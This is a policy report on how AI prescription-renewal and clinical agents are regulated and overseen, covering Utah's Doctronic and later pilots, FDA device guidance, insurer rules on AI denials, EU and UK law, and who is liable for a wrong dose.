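A pilot without any serious harm shows only that the risk is probably below some limit. If each renewal has the same chance, *p*, of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the limit at the usual 95% confidence level, which is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

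| Renewals with no serious harm | Highest compatible rate of harm | Serious harms per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 130 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true harm rate could be far lower than these limits, but the pilot alone could not show it. A rate of 1.2% would be intolerable for a service meant to handle routine renewals, yet a pilot of 250 cases would still find no harm about one time in 20. Pooling all 2,250 prescriptions from nine groups would give a tighter overall limit, but the limit for blood thinners would still be 1.2%, because safe renewals of allergy pills provide almost no evidence about bleeding risk.

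In Phase 1, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the patient, so a clean record reflects the software and the physician together. To estimate how the software would perform alone, the state has to count the unsafe renewals that the software recommended and physicians stopped. That count will miss any that the physicians also overlooked.

Harm can also go unreported, because the original agreement requires Doctronic to report only adverse outcomes "of which Participant becomes aware". If a patient has a bleed in the tenth week of a 90-day supply, the emergency department that treats them may never learn that software renewed the drug. The state could look for such cases by following every patient for several months, or by comparing patients' hospital visits with those of similar patients who got renewals from a clinic.

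### The medical board's objections

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. It warned that patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

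The state refused a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the AI had to assess side effects, interactions and continued effectiveness. Their main reason for continuing was that a physician still approved every renewal. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory and objected that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. They invited the board to review the data and help assess future proposals.

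The state's main reason justified continuing Phase 1 but did not address the board's concern about later phases. The pilot is meant to find out whether physicians can stop approving every renewal. The state made a better argument in a May memorandum, which said that many renewals handled by clinicians also fall short of the board's ideal. A covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little attention to recent tests. But the state conceded in the memorandum that precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, so nobody can yet say whether Doctronic's software is better or worse than ordinary practice.

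John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, feared that the pilots would start a "slippery slope" from prescriptions to diagnostic tests, according to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), which is sympathetic to the pilot. Within four months Utah had approved software that diagnoses acne. This partly bears out his worry, although the approval came through a separate agreement with stricter terms.

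Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, raised a related concern that companies could change a product after approval without the same scrutiny. Mello also found the contract unclear on whether Doctronic would be accountable for injuries, TechTarget reports. The state has since listed Mello as a member of its health care AI advisory group.

### Does the software need the patient's full record?

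The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, examined whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's existing EHR before renewing a prescription. Surescripts mainly shows which prescriptions a patient has filled. An EHR may also contain:

- laboratory results, such as tests of kidney function
- trends in blood pressure and heart rate
- new diagnoses or a pregnancy that the patient did not mention
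- allergies and reactions to a single dose
- hospital discharge summaries and specialists' notes, which may show that someone stopped or changed the drug
- clinicians' own concerns, for example that the patient is not taking the medicine

The office considered three options. Option A would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's EHR or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician. Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these on the first or second visit, but a patient could decline both, give a reason and still get the renewal. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

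The office chose Option B. It argued that clinicians and pharmacists often renew prescriptions without a full record. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office also feared that Option A would exclude patients without a regular doctor, an estimated 22.1% of Utah adults. Going without medicine can harm patients too. Option B would also produce data on why people don't connect their records.

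The memorandum acknowledges the weak points of this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient's history. Older records are most useful for managing chronic disease, which is the care Doctronic's patients need.

The case against Option A is weaker than the office suggests. Under Option A, patients with no regular doctor could still have used the service after one free telehealth call, so it would have excluded only those who refused the call. The office also relied on physicians' review of every renewal in Phase 1, but that review will end, and Option B could remain in force afterward. Even during Phase 1, a reviewing physician cannot see laboratory results that nobody retrieved.

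Its other main argument was that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the signed list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself calls kidney tests relevant; lisinopril, which requires kidney and potassium tests; and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors normally adjust using blood tests. The missing record could matter a great deal for patients on these drugs.

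The memorandum goes on to propose stricter rules for several higher-risk drugs, which fits poorly with its claim that the list had already removed the main dangers:

| Drugs | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other drugs for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate if any answer is yes. Start with 30 days, require current laboratory results and a physician visit at about day 90, then a physician review twice a year |
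| Steroids such as prednisone | Never renew a short, tapering course automatically. For long-term use, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | Require a basic blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These rules address each drug's particular danger and would help a patient on apixaban more than a general promise to escalate complex cases. The state has removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills.

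The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service contradicted its role in the pilot. Patients had to accept that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services created no doctor-patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and, for AI renewals, lifting the damages cap and removing the denial of a doctor-patient relationship. It now bars companies in the pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure. These rules address part of Mello's criticism, although a patient would still have to prove that a renewal caused the injury.

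### The October 2026 pilots

On October 5, Utah announced three more clinical pilots. It had already approved a pilot by Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines other than benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The software must refer the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

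The law firm Holland & Knight describes the October agreements in its analysis *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) adds details about the acne pilot.

| Pilot | What the software does | Main limits | Review in the first phase | Conditions for less review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
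| Nolla Health | Scores acne from face photos, then starts or renews a treatment | Eight medicines applied to the skin; adults only; no severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding | Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients | At least 95% agreement with physicians, no missed hard stops and state approval |
| August AI | Renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days | Non-controlled maintenance drugs for stable adults; no new drugs or dose changes | A licensed prescriber reviews every refill in advance | Benchmarks in its agreement and written state approval |
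| Expect Fitness | Assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and drafts pelvic floor exercise plans | Physical therapy for problems such as incontinence and pelvic pain | A licensed physical therapist reviews the plans | Benchmarks in its agreement and written state approval |

In Nolla's second phase, the software will send prescriptions for the next 400 patients straight to the pharmacy, and physicians will review them weekly. After that, physicians will review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. HealthDay describes one physician reviewing each prescription in the first phase, but the state and Holland & Knight both specify two. A second physician helps with evaluation as well as safety, because the state can compare the software's disagreements with the doctors to the doctors' disagreements with each other.

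Nolla's first prescriptions are probably less dangerous than Doctronic's renewals, even though a first prescription sounds like a bigger step. The main side effects of Nolla's medicines are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream, whereas a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner can be fatal. The Nolla pilot also has stricter rules than Doctronic's original agreement. Doctronic's software reached 91% agreement on recommended renewals, which would not meet Nolla's 95% threshold, though the tasks differ and a request for more information is not quite a rejection.

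Even Nolla's threshold allows considerable uncertainty. If physicians agree with the software in 95 of the first 100 cases, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The software must also miss no hard stops, which are conditions that must block a prescription or send it to a physician. How well this tests the software depends on how many patients have a hard stop. If only 10 of the first 100 do and the software catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. The state could get a much better estimate by adding test cases with known hard stops, without putting any patient at risk.

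The newer rules also require companies running the acne and physical therapy pilots to report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the software's autonomous work and returns every case to physician review. Doctronic's original agreement has no comparable automatic step, but it gives the state a general power to change or end the pilot.

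The state has also given outsiders a larger role in checking the pilots. Nolla met with the medical board before its approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions. Independent auditors and academic health organizations are to examine anonymized decision logs and test the safeguards. Officials also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

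As of early December 2026, neither Utah nor Doctronic appears to have published results beyond the first five months or announced a move to Phase 2. Doctronic's first term ended in October. The AI office had to decide on any extension before then, but there appears to be no public notice of a decision. The October pilots are about two months old, so it is too early to judge how they perform with less physician review.

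## Laws on who must make the final decision

No US law requires a person to approve everything an AI agent does in a hospital. Device law sets requirements based on the kind of software the agent is, prescribing law governs who may issue an order, and insurance law allows only clinicians to refuse payment in some cases. An agent that renews a prescription and then asks the insurer to pay for it can fall under all three.

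The law is simplest for prescribing. Under federal law, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a licensed practitioner, and each state decides who qualifies. Utah therefore had to suspend its licensing rules before software could renew prescriptions there. In other states, an agent may draft a prescription, but a licensed prescriber must authorize it.

### Four conditions for staying outside device regulation

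Much of the software that advises clinicians never goes through the FDA. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some of it from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on what qualifies. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
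2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first two conditions concern the software's inputs. The FDA (2026) explains that a program that turns a test's electrical response into a potassium level is a device, but a potassium result already in the EHR is medical information. A single blood glucose result is also medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern.

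The third condition excludes software that replaces or directs a clinician's judgment. It also excludes software that advises patients or caregivers, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules against some low-risk products of that kind.

The fourth condition matters most for human responsibility. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data for the particular patient. For example, the lisinopril agent would have to show the doctor that it found no recent potassium result. In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

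But the fourth condition depends on what the developer intends the product to make possible. It does not require doctors to carry out the review, and software does not become a device because a doctor approves its drafts after five seconds. In experiments, physicians often accepted wrong advice that they could have checked, so a product could meet the condition and still mislead many of its users.

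A clinician's sign-off does not by itself satisfy the other three conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft X-ray reports for a physician to review. Both analyze images, so they fail the first condition however carefully the radiologist reads the draft. The FDA has given both its "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up development and review but does not authorize their sale.

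### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on January 6 and issued a further version on January 29. The most important change is that the FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a single course of action, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one recommendation to avoid oversight, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

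This is "enforcement discretion", which is weaker than an exemption. Cooley describes such software as potentially outside the device definition, but the FDA only promises not to enforce its device rules against it, and could reverse that policy without a new law. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026) supports the policy and asks the FDA to make it permanent.

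The FDA also relaxed its approach to risk scores. It will generally not regulate software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking, weight and a blood test, but it will still regulate a version that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, it will generally not regulate software that suggests a care pathway for chronic back pain, but it will regulate software that does so for acute back pain after an injury, because the patient may need immediate treatment.

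Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, now appears under the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that urgency makes this bias worse because the user has no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that the agency cites only one article on the subject, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The FDA could have cited better evidence, but randomized trials with physicians have since supported its concern.

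The four conditions are law, but the guidance is the FDA's interpretation and does not bind developers. They may show in some other way that they meet the conditions.

### Why an agent fits the exemption poorly

The exemption describes software that gives a clinician information and leaves the clinician to act on it. The FDA gives the example of a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. A program that warned about high potassium before a lisinopril renewal would be similar. If it also stopped the lisinopril by itself, it would no longer be supporting a professional's decision, and no one would have a recommendation to review beforehand.

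An agent can also cross the line partway through a task. The FDA assesses software by function, and one product can combine functions that are devices with others that are not. For the renewal agent, the result might look like this:

| Function | Likely position under federal device law |
|---|---|
| Books a blood test that a doctor has ordered | Outside device regulation, because a separate exclusion covers administrative support such as scheduling |
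| Summarizes the chart and suggests renewing lisinopril | Outside it, or subject to enforcement discretion, if the doctor can check the basis |
| Tells the patient to skip tonight's dose | Probably a device, because the advice goes to a patient |
| Changes the dose without a clinician's decision | Probably a device, because the software replaces the clinician's judgment |
| Recommends emergency treatment for dangerously high potassium | Probably a device, because the decision is time-critical |

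The second row is less secure than it looks, because a doctor can review the basis for a suggestion only if the agent shows what it searched for and which records it relied on. An agent that chooses its own steps may search differently and rely on different records for each patient, so a developer would have to build a display that can show searches nobody planned.

If software counts as a device, its developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it. A narrow agent can get that permission, as UpDoc, the insulin program, did on December 23, 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc as a deterministic protocol with a conversational interface. UpDoc is therefore a weak precedent for an agent whose language model chooses the dose.

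### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper has no legal force. The FDA says on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new powers from Congress to do what the paper discusses.

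The paper rates risk by how independently the software acts and how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from providing general information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, to giving advice that directs someone to act, then acting under a clinician's supervision, and finally acting autonomously.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the FDA's examples of risk levels. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, is high risk even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than autonomously starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Moving from drafting a lisinopril renewal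 to sending it would raise the risk even though the severity stays the same.

Developers could not make a firm instruction less directive by adding "talk to your doctor." The FDA would judge a conversation by how it realistically develops, since a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. When software decides who needs urgent care, the FDA counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors, so an agent that sends everybody to the emergency department out of caution would score badly.

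Developers cannot yet tell from the grid what evidence to collect. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not specified what scrutiny each part of the grid would receive, or how the parts correspond to the three existing classes of medical device. The FDA's paper also does not settle which functions are devices. The FDA says only that some agents may not be subject to device regulation and others could be, depending on what they do.

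### Evaluating software like a clinician

Nobody can test a device on every question a patient might type, so the FDA borrows an approach from medical training, where licensing bodies don't test doctors on every possible patient either. A developer would first run the finished product through many test cases, a step the FDA calls benchmarking, and then confirm the results under clinical conditions.

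The FDA lists ten areas for benchmarking, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended use, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses for patients with poor kidney function, and performing equally well for patients with different accents. One area, specific to agents, covers whether the agent plans safely, detects when a tool returns an error, and stops for a human before an irreversible action. Hospitals now write that last requirement into an agent's scope themselves, and the benchmark would make it part of a federal test.

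Clinical confirmation could take any of five forms, which expose patients to increasing risk:

1. The developer runs the product on past patients' data.
2. The product runs alongside real care, but nobody treating the patient sees its output. This is "shadow deployment".
3. Actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge the product's output on real cases.
5. Researchers conduct a prospective study, possibly a randomized trial.

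Not every product would need the fifth. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward.

Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA's suggestion that a device might have to perform "as well as, or better than, a reference clinician". For some uses, the comparison might instead involve the clinician and device together. The choice matters for agents that need approval. In Google's study of AMIE, the physicians who reviewed the AI's diagnoses made more of them worse than better, so a good score for the software alone would be weak evidence of how well the two perform together.

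The analogy with doctors is also limited because an AI model can change soon after it passes a test. The company that supplies the underlying model can update it without the device maker's involvement, and the FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes. The agency is also considering letting model developers voluntarily file confidential descriptions of their models for device makers to cite, though filing one would not count as approval of the model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also raises a concern about agents that control another medical device. For example, an agent that adjusts an infusion pump could pass its error directly to the patient.

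A license also gives the state a person it can discipline. Software can pass a competency test without anyone accepting responsibility for what it does afterward. Digital Health Insights says it is unclear how the "average clinician" standard would fit with liability for harm.

### What the comments asked for

The comment period closed on October 19 with more than 500 comments submitted, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They conflict on several points.

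Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible instead of doctors. Business groups are more concerned with predictability. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the framework's two axes but opposes using them as an unofficial new classification system. It wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on each axis. Otherwise, it warns, a small difference in how a company describes its product could lead to much heavier requirements, and companies would design products around the boundaries instead of the risks.

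The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" and would rather have developers show that a product performs defined tasks under defined conditions, such as gathering information or recognizing when to escalate. This is sensible for the narrow agents that hospitals use. Someone who wants an agent to renew lisinopril needs to know how often it renews the wrong dose, and a general score for medical knowledge would not show that. The Chamber's case is weaker when it urges the FDA not to presume that software for patients is riskier. It argues that safeguards matter more than the type of user, but a patient alone at home is usually worse than a nurse at spotting a wrong dose.

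Innolitics strongly supports shifting the burden of evidence from before a product is sold to afterward. It argues that a study before launch tests one fixed version and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Both arguments have some merit, but monitoring only finds a failure once the product is in use, when it may already have harmed patients. Innolitics also sells services to the companies that would save money. The shift looks reasonable for a skin cream but much less so for a blood thinner.

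Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health center, has said that the goal is formal guidance. Covington expects this to take several months or years, since key guidance on AI devices came only years after the FDA's first discussion paper in 2019. Congress might act separately. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act, which would divide AI products between the FDA and ONC and let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. The draft is not law, and comments on it were due on December 1.

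### Insurers may automate approvals more freely than denials

Insurance law is much more specific about when a person must decide. Legislators have mostly let software approve care but required that a clinician make any decision to refuse it, because a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated.

California's SB 1120, the best-known of these laws, took effect in January 2025. It lets insurers use AI to review requests for care, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The AI's review must also take into account the patient's own history and circumstances, rather than rely solely on data about groups of patients. Several other states have passed similar laws, and Medicare has its own rules.

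| Rule | Decision that needs a human | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues |
| Texas, SB 815 (since September 2025) | Any adverse determination, which an automated system may not make even partly | Reviewers working under the direction of a Texas-licensed physician |
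| Arizona, HB 2175 (since July 2026) | Denying a claim or prior authorization on grounds of medical necessity | The insurer's medical director, who must review each denial and use independent medical judgment |
| Medicare Advantage, the private plans within Medicare | Refusing all or part of a request on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field |
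| WISeR, a pilot in traditional Medicare | Deciding that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules | A licensed clinician with relevant expertise |

State laws leave a large gap because most American workers with insurance through an employer belong to plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely prevents states from regulating those plans. The Doctors Not AI Act, which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced in the House on September 1, might close part of this gap but has not become law. ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would require a licensed clinician with relevant expertise to assess the case independently before an insurer could deny coverage for lack of medical necessity. Insurers would also have to tell patients whether AI was involved.

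Medicare Advantage plans may use algorithms, but they must base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances. The federal Medicare agency, CMS, told plans in 2024 that a prediction of how long a patient will need nursing care cannot by itself justify ending payment. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict in this way. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because Medicare law displaced them, but let the patients' breach of contract claims continue.

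The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) program brought AI review to traditional Medicare, which had required little prior authorization. Since January 2026, technology companies have used AI to screen requests for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. A clinician makes the final decision to refuse a request, but works for a company that earns a share of the money Medicare saves and so gains from refusals. CMS adjusts the payments for quality, which reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

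These rules all specify who must decide, but they generally don't say how long that person must spend on each decision. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the report was accurate, a licensed physician nominally made every one of those decisions. Arizona's requirement of individual review and independent judgment addresses such cursory review more directly than a license requirement does, but a regulator would need timing data from the insurer's logs to enforce it.

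Hospitals submit these requests. In a survey by Innovaccer, a health data and AI company, and CHIME, an association of health care technology executives, 72% of providers still handled prior authorization by hand. Innovaccer sells software for this work and is one of the companies screening requests under WISeR, so it has an interest in both how requests are submitted and how they are screened.

The laws above bind the insurer and do not require a doctor to approve each request a hospital's agent submits. But the insurer's reviewer sees only what the agent sent, so a qualified clinician could follow every rule in the table and still refuse needed treatment because the agent left out a test result. Federal deadlines will leave less time to catch such omissions. Since January 2026, many plans have had to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and ordinary ones within seven days, and from January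 2027 they must accept requests through a FHIR connection. Software could then handle both sides of the exchange until someone has to sign a refusal.

### Drug makers and the EU's Annex 22

Drug factories have stricter rules than clinics on who takes responsibility. In the EU, a named specialist with legally defined training and experience, called a "Qualified Person", must certify every batch of medicine before it goes on sale. An AI agent could assemble the batch records, but the Qualified Person would still have to certify the batch.

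Annex 22 would add rules on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice standards, which drug makers must follow. The European Commission published a draft for consultation in July 2025 and took comments until October 7. The terms below come from that draft, which is not binding, so a manufacturer would need to check them against any text adopted since.

For critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft permits only models that are static (they do not keep learning during use) and deterministic (the same input always produces the same output). A fixed image model that detects cracked vials could qualify. Generative AI and large language models should not be used for critical purposes, which would exclude nearly every agent of the kind hospitals use.

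A drug maker could use a language model for non-critical tasks, such as drafting a training document. Adequately qualified and trained staff would then be responsible for making sure each output was suitable.

The draft's rules on human review are unusually realistic. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person will check its output, it must monitor that person's performance as it would for any other manual process. It must also keep records of the reviews, and for some uses the operator may have to check every output. Hospitals have no equivalent general duty, and adopting one would be useful.

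### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the company that develops a high-risk system (the "provider") and the organization that uses it (the "deployer"). A hospital is normally a deployer.

Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also requires the design to help them stay aware of automation bias. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

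The Act doesn't require a doctor to approve every action. The degree of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so reviewing actions afterwards could be enough for some agents. The overseer doesn't have to belong to a particular profession, but must have authority and support. A hospital that expected a doctor to approve 200 actions an hour would struggle to argue that the doctor had adequate support.

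These duties apply later than the EU first planned. Amendments in 2026 postponed them as follows:

| Type of high-risk AI | Health care example | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists individually | Triage of emergency patients; pricing of health insurance | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment | Most software that guides diagnosis or treatment | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

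An agent that only books appointments is probably not high-risk. If the clinic also lets it decide how urgently callers with chest pain need help, it may come under the first row. The second row could change again, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

Even before then, EU device law applies, and it has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. The EU's highest court decided in 2017 that software which checks a prescription against a patient's own data for interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device. The FDA lists drug-interaction alerts among the functions it normally does not regulate as devices. The same product may therefore need an outside assessment in the EU but not in the United States. EU data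 protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them.

### The UK position

The UK has no general AI law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates AI with a medical purpose as a medical device, under rules derived from older EU law. Prescription-only medicines need a prescription from an authorized practitioner, and software is not one, so a pilot like Utah's would require a change in the law.

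The most concrete duty in England comes from two NHS safety standards for health software, which require both the manufacturer and the organization that deploys the software to appoint a clinical safety officer. Each officer must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The officers approve the software's risk assessment before it goes into use, but they don't review its individual decisions. This puts a named, qualified person in charge of the agent's scope, which may improve safety more than requiring an additional person to sign each prescription.

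Under data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a significant decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act loosened the restrictions on such decisions in general but kept tight limits on those that rely on health data. A doctor who clicks "approve" without reading may not count as meaningfully involved, though courts have yet to decide how much attention is enough.

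### Who may be liable for a wrong dose

Suppose the cardiologist in the earlier example cut the patient's lisinopril from 40 to 20 milligrams, but news of the change never reached the clinic. The agent drafts a renewal for 40. A doctor with 30 more drafts in the queue attests to it in five seconds. The patient's blood pressure falls too low, and they faint and break a hip. Under US law, which varies by state, the patient could sue the doctor, the clinic or hospital, and the agent's developer.

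The doctor owes the patient the care that a reasonably competent doctor would take in the same situation. The attestation would make it hard to argue that the software made the decision. The most important factor would be what the doctor could have seen. If the screen showed the cardiologist's note beside the draft, approving 40 milligrams would look careless. If no system available to the clinic contained the change, a careful doctor might have made the same mistake, and the patient would have to show that a reasonable doctor would have asked about recent changes.

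Courts have not settled how far a reasonable doctor may rely on an agent. Doctors rely on a laboratory's potassium result without repeating the test, and they might one day trust a well-tested agent in a similar way. But the more a hospital's policy presents the doctor as the safeguard, the harder it becomes for the doctor to claim that relying on the agent was reasonable.

The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of its employees, though often not for that of independent contractors. It can also be negligent in its own right. The patient's lawyers would ask why it gave one doctor so many drafts, whether it knew that outside medication changes often went missing, and whether its agent had permission to draft renewals without checking pharmacy records. They would find much of this in the logs. A record of hundreds of five-second approvals could help the doctor, because it suggests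 that the hospital knew its reviews were too quick and let them continue.

The developer's position is the least certain. The patient could claim that the design was defective because it didn't show the age of the medication list, or that the developer failed to warn that the agent might miss outside changes. The developer would probably reply that its software worked as intended on a wrong record and that a doctor approved the result. Three questions would then arise that courts have not resolved for AI agents:

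- Is the agent a product? Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, generally applies to products, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is one.
- Does a warning to the doctor suffice? Makers of drugs and devices can often meet their duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient. This makes less sense the more the software acts without the doctor.
- Does the doctor's carelessness relieve the developer? An intervening mistake usually does so only if it was unforeseeable, and hurried approval is easy to foresee.

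The Supreme Court has held that the FDA's strictest form of device approval blocks many state-law suits against the developer. Clearance through the quicker route that UpDoc used, which relies on similarity to an existing product, generally doesn't block them. Software that isn't regulated as a device gets neither FDA scrutiny nor this protection.

Several defendants may share liability for damages. If a jury set damages at $1 million and put 50% of the fault on the doctor, 30% on the hospital and 20% on the developer, the developer might owe $200,000 in one state, while in another the patient could collect the full sum from any of the three. Contracts can shift the cost between a hospital and its vendor, so a hospital has reason to check for clauses that make it cover the vendor's losses. Such a contract doesn't normally take away the rights of a patient who never signed it, although Utah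 found a company asking patients directly to accept liability limits.

The provider groups that want developers to be accountable are potential defendants themselves, but they have a good case when the fault is in the design, since a doctor can't inspect or repair the model. But in this example, the hospital chose how many drafts the doctor had to review and which records the agent could search. Making the developer pay for everything would weaken the hospital's reason to fix either.

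European patients will soon have a clearer claim against developers. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies strict liability to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The patient would still face the question of whether an agent that correctly followed an outdated medication list was defective.

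## How faults in patient records mislead an agent

An outdated medication list like the one in the lisinopril example is an ordinary fault, and an agent will run into many others. Doctors run into them too, but an agent reads more of the record than a doctor has time for, and it may act on a wrong entry before anyone questions it.

### Why one patient has several records

A patient with a heart condition may see a family doctor, a cardiologist at another hospital, an outside laboratory and two pharmacies. Each keeps its own record, and the insurer keeps another made up of bills. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* explains that every visit adds data to the system of the organization that provided the care, and that those data may never be linked correctly to the rest. Records can be divided even within one health system. The average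 health system, counting its outpatient clinics and affiliated providers, is associated with 18 EHR vendors, according to *Optimization of the Electronic Health Record for Research*.

Hospitals now exchange records much more easily, but outside records are often kept separate from the main chart. For example, Epic's Care Everywhere feature can display a heart ultrasound from another hospital without listing it among the chart's procedures. An agent that searches only that list might order a second scan. The standard summary documents that systems exchange also contain limited data, and Michael Attilio, chief medical information officer of Rome Health, says in TechTarget's *EHR interoperability gaps threaten to limit AI's potential* that AI needs much more.

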